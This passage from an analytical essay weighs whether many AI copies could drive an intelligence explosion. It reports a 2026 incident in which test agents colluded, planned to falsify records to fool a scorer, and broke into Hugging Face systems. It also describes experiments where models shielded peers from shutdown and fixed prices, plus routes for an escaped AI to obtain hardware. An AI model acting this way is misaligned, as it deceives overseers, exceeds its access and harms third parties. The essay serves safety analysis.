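or 20 million researchers. A day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. But Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs may need much more computing power, and that a large share of useful intellectual work may require these larger models.

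| Cost of running an expert-level AI, compared with today's models | Researchers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| 10 times as much | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million |
| 100 times as much | 200,000 | 20,000 to 2 million |
| 10,000 times as much | 2,000 | 200 to 20,000 |

Even if AI work took 100 times as much computing power, the AI workforce would still be far larger than the human one. The two would be equal only if it took several thousand times as much. If the computing power needed for a fixed piece of AI work keeps falling at least fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase would be offset in a little over three years.

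The figure also assumes that OpenAI uses all of its inference capacity for AI researchers and none for customers. If the company kept nine-tenths of it for customers, it could run 2 million researchers at today's cost. The half a million tokens is the amount the models wrote during the tasks, which is a poor guide to how much an AI would have to write to do a day's work as well as a good researcher.

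The estimate reflects both how fast the copies work and how many there are. At 100 tokens a second, a copy writes half a million tokens, a working day's worth, in about 83 minutes. Running without stopping, it does about 17 working days' worth every 24 hours. OpenAI would therefore have only about 1.2 million copies running at any moment. They would be easier to organise than 20 million separate researchers, because each copy can carry a longer piece of work through by itself.

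Such headcounts are common in arguments for an intelligence explosion. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes hundreds of millions of AIs compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses that the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the double digits. Replacing them with millions of copies would be like going from a single family doing all AI research to a city the size of New York.

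The workforce would also grow without any new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if efficiency keeps improving at its present pace once AI does all the research, the number of automated researchers would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. Gains in capability add no workers but raise the limit on what research can achieve.

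### Why twice as many copies don't do twice as much

As Trammell explains, two research teams that do the same work achieve little more than one, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of cars made. Extra researchers help only as far as somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

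Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each copy picks one at random. On average, n copies will try 100 × (1 − 0.99^n) different ideas. A hundred copies will try about 63, and two hundred about 87, so the second hundred adds less than half as much as the first. Identical copies with identical instructions might do even worse, since they would tend to pick the same idea. A coordinator could give each of the first hundred copies a different idea, but would then have nothing new for the next hundred.

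Some steps must also happen in order, which by Amdahl's law limits the gain from any number of copies. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, however good, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Long AI experiments limit the gain from more copies in the same way.

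Many copies of an AI could not try every possible model at once. Even if each weight in a model of 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A device able to store them all would be too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Organising the work also takes effort. A group of n copies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten copies have 45 possible links between them and a million have about 500 billion. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) identifies this growth as a possible bottleneck for large teams and suggests sorting the agents into clusters first.

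Human organisations handle the same problem with managers. If each manager supervises ten people, a million workers need six levels of management and about 111,000 managers, which is only 11% more staff. Losing information is a bigger problem. If each manager passes on 90% of what matters, only about half of it (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53) reaches the top.

#### A ceiling that moves

Economists' models of research allow for some duplication through the λ in the growth equation, but they assume that a company can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. Trammell rejects this assumption. He models useful research effort as the smaller of the effort available and the amount that existing *parallelization technology* can put to use at once. Parallelization technology is his term for anything that helps people or AIs divide, coordinate and combine work, such as the software Anthropic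 uses to run teams of agents.

If today's tools let a laboratory make good use of only 10,000 researchers at once, a company with 20 million copies of an AI would progress no faster than one with 10,000 until the tools improved. It could assign the idle copies to improve the tools, but only a limited number could usefully work on that at once, too.

The effect of full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard prediction still holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

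Past data can't settle which case applies. Trammell thinks that the scarcity of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of organising them, so the historical record contains little evidence of the ceiling. An r above 1, measured on human research communities, could therefore be correct for the past but wrong for 20 million copies. He expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling, because new copies need no years of education and can share code and experiment logs immediately. His argument shows that the usual case for an explosion lacks a necessary number, the height of the ceiling, but he doesn't estimate that height or how fast it changes.

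The table assumes that a company replaces its 2,000 human researchers with either 200,000 or 20 million equally good AIs, and that the pace of research grows in proportion to the number of researchers raised to some power.

| Power | Pace with 200,000 AI researchers | Pace with 20 million AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (the λ in Chan and colleagues' example) | 630 times as fast | 400,000 times as fast |
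| 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

At the bottom of the table, it hardly matters whether an expert-level AI costs the same as today's models or a hundred times more. The power matters far more than the number of copies, and it is also the figure we know least about.

### Experiments with teams of agents

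Researchers have begun to measure what extra copies add, though so far mostly in small groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful of these experiments, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and the system merged their answers. In the second, they talked to each other directly. In the third, a lead agent gave out the work and checked it. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct talk between the others.

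The results depended mainly on the task. On financial analysis, which breaks up into separate questions, a team under a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. On web browsing, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher than the single agent.

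Teams also spread mistakes: errors grew 17.2-fold by the final result when agents worked independently with no check on their answers, and 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked the work. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that better models may gain less from working in groups.

However, Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same total amount of computing. This is a fair way to compare designs, but it left each agent in a team with less computing than the single agent had. A company that rents more machines to run more copies doesn't face that trade-off. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to use a fixed amount of computing, but weaker evidence about what a team could achieve with much more.

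*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-72B, taking multiple-choice exams. In abstract algebra, two agents scored 60.78%, four scored 72.55% and eight scored 64.71%. In philosophy the score peaked at four and six agents, and in college physics it dropped at eight. The decline also appeared when the length of the text each agent had to read stayed fixed, so the paper attributes it to coordination overhead rather than overlong text. But the differences may be small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/51, and if each exam had only 51 questions, the fall in algebra from four agents to eight was only four answers.

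Groups of AI agents can work together poorly even when agents lose nothing by helping each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that increasing the group from 10 agents to 20 usually raised the total output of competent models but lowered efficiency per agent for all of them. Efficiency fell from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini, which had seemed to cooperate well in the smaller group. Models that were poor at cooperating sometimes broke down completely.

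In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to talk to. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested this idea on AI agents. Efficiency per agent rose at first as the group grew, but then coordination costs brought diminishing returns. The paper proposes a remedy that also comes from Brooks, a "surgical team" in which fixed roles limit who has to talk to whom.

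Copies can also work on separate projects, so that they rarely need to communicate. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that develops many ideas, proposals, experiments and papers at once, reusing the same instructions for each. The hard part is then choosing which projects should continue, which results need criticism and which lines of work should stop. If one model makes all these choices, its errors of judgement affect the whole system.

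The largest group with a reported size had only 20 members, so these results are weak evidence about what a million copies could do. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and recording when the added agents mostly repeat each other's work. He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) has estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, which would give a baseline for judging the agents.

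### Naam's case against swarms

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working at the same time for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the number of agents doesn't show how much each one contributed. To find that out, someone would have to give the same problem to only a hundred agents, or a thousand.

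His main claim is that adding agents increases speed but adds very little intelligence. More agents finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He ranks the possibilities from accelerating returns down to a complete plateau. Logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to the score, are near the bottom, and he thinks the best evidence on larger teams suggests returns that weak or weaker. Such returns could not sustain an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

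The distinction between speed and intelligence is less clear than Naam's argument requires. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about a hundred years of continuous work. If the work had divided perfectly, one agent would have needed about a century to do it. In practice, an agent can't solve a problem that would take it a century. So speed alone can extend what an AI can do, at least where the work can be divided.

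Naam also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If we treat the tokens as labour, this corresponds to a power of about 0.1, the bottom row of the table above. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because experiments need chips as well as labour, and researchers may have used the tokens to choose better experiments instead of running more of them. Naam's charts also extend curves from today's experiments to a billion agents, far beyond the data. He admits that the experiments are imperfect and that he may have to change his mind.

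What many copies can achieve depends largely on what kind of discoveries AI research still needs. Naam expects that self-improvement will require conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that copies of today's models will keep making them. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AIs already excel, where persistence turns up many easy results that people had overlooked. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many small changes that add up, which supports Patel to some extent. A million copies could look for such changes in parallel, but if each change alters which others will work, the copies have to find them one after another, and most will have to wait.

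### Work that divides well

Genewein and colleagues give several examples of what AI can already do on a large scale. In one, AI translated Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. It translated roughly 500,000 lines of code in under two weeks, or more than 35,000 lines a day.

Translating a program suits a group of copies unusually well. The old version already defines what the new one should do, different copies can work on different files, and tests can check whether both versions behave the same. Deciding what to build, the difficult part of most software projects, was already done. The port shows that AI can complete an enormous amount of well-specified work, but it is weak evidence that copies could design a new system of the same size.

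The same list includes a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and an AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. These jobs consist of many separate problems, so one copy's failure doesn't affect the others.

A lot of harmful work can be split into separate tasks. Someone who wants to defraud a million people, or look for weaknesses in a million computers, has a million such tasks and may need to succeed at only a small fraction of them. Copies of an AI don't have to combine into a greater intelligence to do this, so Naam's argument, even if entirely right, doesn't reduce the danger.

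### Where would the copies run?

Copies that work for a company run on machines the company owns or rents, but copies that escaped their owner's control would need to find their own hardware. Sotala suggested that an AI might buy hardware or take it illegally through a *botnet*, a network of computers that an attacker has secretly infected. He cited estimates that botnets range from a few thousand to 350,000 machines.

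By his figures, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science, got about 10^15 operations a second from 290,000 machines, about 3% of what the same number of top personal computers could manage in theory. At the same rate per machine, a botnet of 350,000 would supply roughly 1.2 × 10^15. That is enough for 12,000 human-level minds by Sotala's low estimate for the brain (10^11), but only one by the estimate based on Davidson and colleagues (about 10^15).

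Personal computers have become faster since, but leading AI models have outgrown them. Even at one bit per weight, a model with the 10 trillion weights of Trammell's example would fill the memory of about 80 home computers with 16 gigabytes each, and real models use several bits. To produce each token, data would have to pass through all 80 in turn. If each hop over the internet took 30 thousandths of a second, a token would take 2.4 seconds, and a researcher-day of half a million tokens would take two weeks. The botnet could handle many conversations at once, so its total output would fall less than the speed of each conversation. A small model could run on one good home computer, but it would be less capable.

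A leading model would therefore need machines in data centres. Renting them may be easier than stealing them. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a researcher-day costs $5, so an AI with $1 million could buy 200,000 researcher-days. At a hundred times that price, it could still buy 2,000. But to run copies of itself, it would also need its weights, which developers guard, and a supplier that doesn't check its customers' identities.

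In RepliBench (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided self-replication into separate abilities and tested five leading models on each. It concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating on its own, but that they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. Models have become much more capable since then, so the conclusion that none posed a credible threat is probably more outdated than the rest. Chan and colleagues warn that future systems might keep running outside their developers' machines and form lasting networks that are hard to contain.

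An escaped AI would still begin with far less hardware than its developer has. The developer can run a million copies of the model on fast chips with fast connections, without any theft.

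## Do copies of an AI work together, and for whose ends?

A million copies of an AI can each defraud one person without communicating, but other kinds of harm need cooperation. Copies that tried to hide something from their developer, or to keep control of a computer network against orders, would have to agree on a plan and keep to it. Sotala assumed this cooperation when he compared a copied AI to a society of agents "working in perfect coordination", and he didn't ask whether the copies would want the same thing.

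### "My task" and "the task"

Copies with the same weights respond in the same way to the same input, apart from some randomness that developers usually allow when a model chooses its words. But copies rarely get the same input, and even copies with the same goal can pursue different outcomes. Suppose training produces a model with the *self-regarding* goal of finishing its own task. Each copy then has a different task to finish, and copy A gains nothing when copy B succeeds, much as two chess players who both want to win are pursuing different results. If the model instead has a *shared* goal, such as that a certain disease be cured, all the copies pursue the same outcome, and a cure found by any of them meets the goal of every copy.

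Suppose copies A and B have separate tasks, and each has a 40% chance of finishing and a spare hour. A copy that keeps its hour raises its own chance by 20 percentage points. A copy that gives its hour to the other raises the other's chance by 40 points, because it happens to know what the other is missing. The table gives A's chance first and B's second.

| | B keeps its hour | B gives its hour |
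|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its hour** | 60%, 60% | 100%, 40% |
| **A gives its hour** | 40%, 100% | 80%, 80% |

If the goals are self-regarding, A does better by keeping its hour whatever B does. A gets 60% instead of 40% if B keeps its hour, and 100% instead of 80% if B gives its hour to A. The same holds for B, so both keep their hours and end up at 60%, although both could have had 80%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the copies share the goal of finishing as many tasks as possible, the dilemma disappears, because each gift takes 20 points from the giver and adds 40 to the other copy. Both copies therefore give, and neither has to trust the other.

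Self-regarding copies might still reach 80%, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. Let q be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. A's expected chance of finishing, in percent, is then 40 + 40q if it gives and 100 − 40q if it keeps, so giving is better when q is above 75%. If B is a stranger equally likely to give or keep, q is 50%, and A expects 60% from giving and 80% from keeping. If B is a copy in the same situation, q might be 95%, and A would then expect 78% from giving and 62% from keeping.

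Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theorists object that A's choice has no effect on B's, so A still gains 20 points by keeping its hour. Evidential decision theorists reply that A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do. Predicting what AI systems will do depends less on which side is right than on how models actually choose and how similar the copies' situations are. A copy that has spent a week on one program and a copy that started this morning have read very different things, which lowers q.

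### Bees or lawyers

Carl Shulman considered an extreme case of shared goals in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). In biology, a superorganism is a colony, such as a beehive, whose members act like parts of one body. Shulman wrote about emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, and argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

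Such a group would have an economic advantage. Suppose two companies each need a thousand extra workers for one afternoon. The first company's copies object to deletion, so it has to keep them running at its own expense or guard against those that stall and hide. The second company's copies care only about what the group achieves, so it can create a thousand of them, use them and delete them by evening. Its costs are lower, and it takes over the first company's business. Shulman thought superorganisms might be better able to override human values, but might also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

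AI developers can try to train copies to sacrifice themselves for the group, rather than wait for competition to produce such copies. They have good reasons to, because an AI that accepts its own deletion is cheaper to use and easier to switch off. Self-sacrifice becomes dangerous when the group serves an end that its developer doesn't share.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, argued nearly the opposite. He thought people could readily prevent collusion even among very capable AI systems. They could give the systems different tasks and information, limit communication between them, and reward one for finding faults in another's proposals. On this view, copies are like lawyers who went to the same school and now represent opposing clients. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to haggle over a price, each copy's gains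 come at the other's expense.

The two views differ mainly on where a copy's goals come from. If they come mostly from its instructions, copies with different owners will compete, as Drexler expects. If training has put a goal about the world into the weights that all the copies share, giving them different instructions may not set them against each other.

### A flaw in one copy is a flaw in all

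Copies can fail together without cooperating. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance per day of making a dangerous mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about ten copies make one on a typical day, and somebody will soon notice. If the mistakes come from a shared flaw that the same event triggers everywhere, all 1,000 copies fail at once on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is still ten failures a day, but the company has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no failures in the first fifty days, and may conclude that the system is safe.

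Shared flaws also weaken the checks that Drexler recommends. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of the programs it writes. If a reviewer with different weaknesses misses 10% of these mistakes, 1% of the programs still contain one after review. If the reviewer is a copy of the model and misses 60% of them because it has the same blind spots, 6% of the programs do.

Using a different model helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

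Copies can also pass on flaws that no reviewer would see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone. It named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect appeared when both models came from the same original, but generally not otherwise. A company that trains new copies on text written by old ones could spread a fault this way without any person or copy intending it.

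### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to work alone

The largest body of evidence on how copies treat one another comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

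The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with one another.

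On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a service that other agents also used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and written over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents had found a shortcut to the right answers almost at once. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scoring program would check how they got their answers and reject any reached by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, for instance by falsifying the records of their own actions. This is a large correlated failure, though the message board must have helped to spread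 the mistake.

Some of the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about the scoring. On 11 July one of them found a way in, and about 700 took part in the attack that followed. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main period of recruitment, and over 90% of them quickly joined. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

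### How well they coordinated

One agent with a large computing budget took charge of much of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also invented rules as they went along, such as naming an owner for each piece of shared equipment and letting others veto a risky step.

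These rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared, and the agent that owned it didn't answer. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

In other cases the rules were useless. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Agents ignored requests to pause, overwrote each other's work and posted under each other's names. At least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. OpenAI wrote that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

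The group was effective without perfect coordination. Wijk and colleagues believe it reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. A group of agents can therefore be dangerous without meeting Sotala's standard.

### What were they after?

The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

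| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. They conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scoring program, and that stealing answers was secondary. OpenAI gives more weight to answers, calling the search for solutions online a main cause of the incident. But the two accounts partly agree, since OpenAI also describes how much effort the agents put into satisfying the imagined check.

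On either account, most of the agents were pursuing a self-interested goal, a passing score on their own task. They cooperated because they faced the same obstacle, and one general trick would have got them all past it. Having different tasks did little to divide the copies once those tasks shared a difficulty, although on Drexler's view it should have.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, though. They regularly shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The investigators saw no sign that agents tried to use others' work without contributing.

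Some agents even took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, which is the closest thing on record to Shulman's superorganism. The resemblance is only partial, because some agents needed persuading and recruiters looked for those that had little computing budget left or believed the scoring program would reject them anyway. In the example with the spare hour, a copy in that position would gain nothing by keeping its hour, even if it cared only about itself. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated until others urged it on, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in after being told that the result would save hundreds. The agent that had invented one of these experiments cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the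 risk to its task too high.

Identical weights do not explain the cooperation either, since two different models worked on the same board. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. OpenAI traces the behaviour to its training, in which it had allowed some agents to delegate work to one another. Agents without that permission began to communicate too. In May, one of them left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying the company had trained the research model for persistence and "multiagent collaboration".

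The incident is thus weak evidence that copies cooperate by nature, but much stronger evidence that they will cooperate in practice, because companies want agents that work in teams and train them to do so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the collusion, since collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to work together.

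### Did the copies check one another?

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. In about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some saw no easy way to report the problem or decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others reported to the message board, as if the group were the proper authority.

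In one exception, an agent identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. In another, an agent asked the group for permission to email a researcher from a system the agents had broken into, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The agent that vetoed it had been the first to find a way into Hugging Face. Strangely, it seems to have accepted breaking into a company's computers but not deceiving someone by email.

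This was not a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because OpenAI hadn't assigned any of the agents to watch the others or rewarded them for doing so. The investigation came closer. The records were so long that the three researchers had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. These copies often accepted the reviewed agent's point of view without question, and made mistakes that the researchers took some time to catch. The researchers didn't notice any lies, but they couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Relying on the copies saved a great deal of time but gave weaker evidence on the most important question.

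OpenAI set other limits. The inquiry covered only a period ending on 13 July, although the agents later broke into more of OpenAI's systems. The researchers also couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test whether the agents would have behaved differently if their tasks had been possible, or done something worse in other circumstances.

### Experiments on loyalty and collusion

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues (2026) put seven leading models in situations where doing their job would get another model shut down. Nobody had asked them to protect the other model, but some gave it better marks than it deserved, changed the settings that would have shut it down, or copied its weights to another machine. They went further for a model that had cooperated with them before.

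The experiment can't show that this apparent loyalty is real. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who save their friends, and a model may follow that pattern without any lasting concern for other AIs. The explanation matters less than the result to somebody trying to shut a model down, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when many copies run for months, because a model that is imitating a story may stop acting loyal when the story ends.

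Other experiments studied collusion between AIs with rival interests. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues had AI sellers compete in a simulated market. The sellers were more likely to collude on prices when they could message one another, though this tendency varied by model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business simulations, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded three competitors to fix prices in a simulated vending-machine business. Agents may therefore collude even when their owners compete, since rivals can sometimes do better by cooperating at their customers' expense. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and repeated dealings make cooperation easier.

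Many groups fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records from seven popular systems in which agents work as a team. They identified fourteen kinds of failure, including agents that ignore what others tell them, withhold information or stop before the job is done. Like the agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, these agents were allowed to cooperate and had every reason to, so a common goal doesn't guarantee competent teamwork.

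The difference from the Hugging Face incident may be partly due to scale and time. There, the agents had days to develop their rules, and only one of them had to find the way in, so a plan could succeed even if most of them got in each other's way. Bad coordination does much less harm when one success is enough than when every part of a job has to fit together.

### Coordination that serves the task, and coordination against people

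Copies of an AI that divide up the work on a program and report to a lead agent are coordinating, and so are copies that conspire to escape. How much they cooperate doesn't distinguish the two cases, so it is more useful to ask whose goals the work serves, whether the people responsible have allowed it, and whether they can see and stop it.

The price-fixing agents followed their instructions to seek higher profit, and did so at customers' expense. Better obedience wouldn't have prevented this, because the fault was in the instructions, which left out the law.

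The agents in the Hugging Face incident weren't serving anyone's ends, and they were spoiling OpenAI's attempt to measure their abilities accurately. But they don't seem to have set out to work against people. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive humans, such as a harmless-looking description on a malicious file. When agents planned to falsify records, they meant to fool the automatic scoring program. Their shared goal was also tied to one test, and would presumably have become pointless once the test ended.

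A conspiracy against humans would need a purpose that outlasts the task and that the copies still follow in their other work. The incident provides no evidence of such a purpose, but it shows that agents can acquire most of the means for a conspiracy, including secret communication, stolen passwords, falsified records and members willing to be sacrificed, while pursuing something as trivial as a test score.

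An overseer who saw only these activities would have trouble telling which kind of group this was. The agents' written reasoning helped the investigators here, but such reasoning helps only as long as models write down what they are doing. A clearer test would be whether the group stops when a person with authority tells it to. OpenAI ended the runs from outside, so nobody knows whether these agents would have obeyed.

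## How do the three routes feed one another?

The three routes are partly different ways of using the same resource, computing power. Suppose a developer has just enough to run one copy of a model, and better chips and software then multiply its effective compute by a hundred. It could run a hundred copies at the old speed or, if the hardware allows it, ten copies ten times as fast or one copy a hundred times as fast. It could instead train and run one much larger model.

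### Copies, speed or size

The best purchase depends on the task. For example, a project might take 100 hours, of which 90 can be shared among any number of copies and the other 10 must be done in order.

| What the developer runs | Ordered part | Shared part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at the old speed | 10 hours | 0.9 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 10 copies, each 10 times as fast | 1 hour | 0.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
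| 1 copy, 100 times as fast | 0.1 hours | 0.9 hours | 1 hour |

The single fast copy finishes first because it can do the hundred copies' tasks one after another and is also faster at the steps that must be done in order. If the copies could share all the work, as when translating a hundred separate documents, every option would take one hour. Many copies have an advantage over one fast copy only when something has to happen in many places at once, such as holding a hundred phone calls.

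Developers still mostly run more copies rather than faster ones, because a chip works most efficiently when it serves many conversations together. Running a few of them very fast leaves much of its capacity idle. If a copy needs thirty times as much compute to run ten times as fast, a developer with enough compute for a hundred slow copies can run only three fast ones. But those three finish the project in four hours, well ahead of the hundred slow ones. Some extra speed is worth the lost efficiency when part of the work must happen in order. A fraudster with a million separate victims doesn't have that reason to run copies faster.

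A larger model suits problems that the old one would fail at however long it tried, such as finding the key idea in a proof, but the developer has to train it first. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing to train. Each copy then needs about ten times as much computing to run, so the same enlarged stock of chips can run ten copies once training ends.

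The effect of the hundredfold gain also depends on its source. Extra chips mostly allow more copies to run. Software that needs fewer operations per word can also make each copy faster. A more efficient training method leads to better models but doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to run them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year for running models and three- to sixfold a year for training them.

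### Eleven times as much every year

At recent rates, a hundredfold gain takes about two years. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in computing per dollar, in spending on hardware and in the efficiency of algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten because each factor is uncertain. Removing one factor at a time shows how much it contributes.

| What stops growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a hundredfold gain | Growth over five years |
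|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25-fold | 1.9 years | 180,000-fold |
| Computing per dollar | 7.5-fold | 2.3 years | 24,000-fold |
| Spending on hardware | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years | 1,800-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.75-fold | 3.5 years | 740-fold |

Algorithms contribute most and better chips least. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of the range for training, the full product rises to 22.5. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites a separate Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is 3.3-fold a year, fairly close to the 3.75 for hardware in the last row.

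The table assumes that removing one factor doesn't affect the others. This probably overstates the remaining growth, because researchers need chips to test their algorithms. If a halt in spending growth also slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

Genewein and colleagues also extend the trend for a decade, which gives a factor of 10 billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. But spending would have to grow about 9,500-fold, which no economy could support. Even with flat spending, the fourfold yearly fall in computing cost would by then allow about a million instances for each one today.

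### From copies to chips and back

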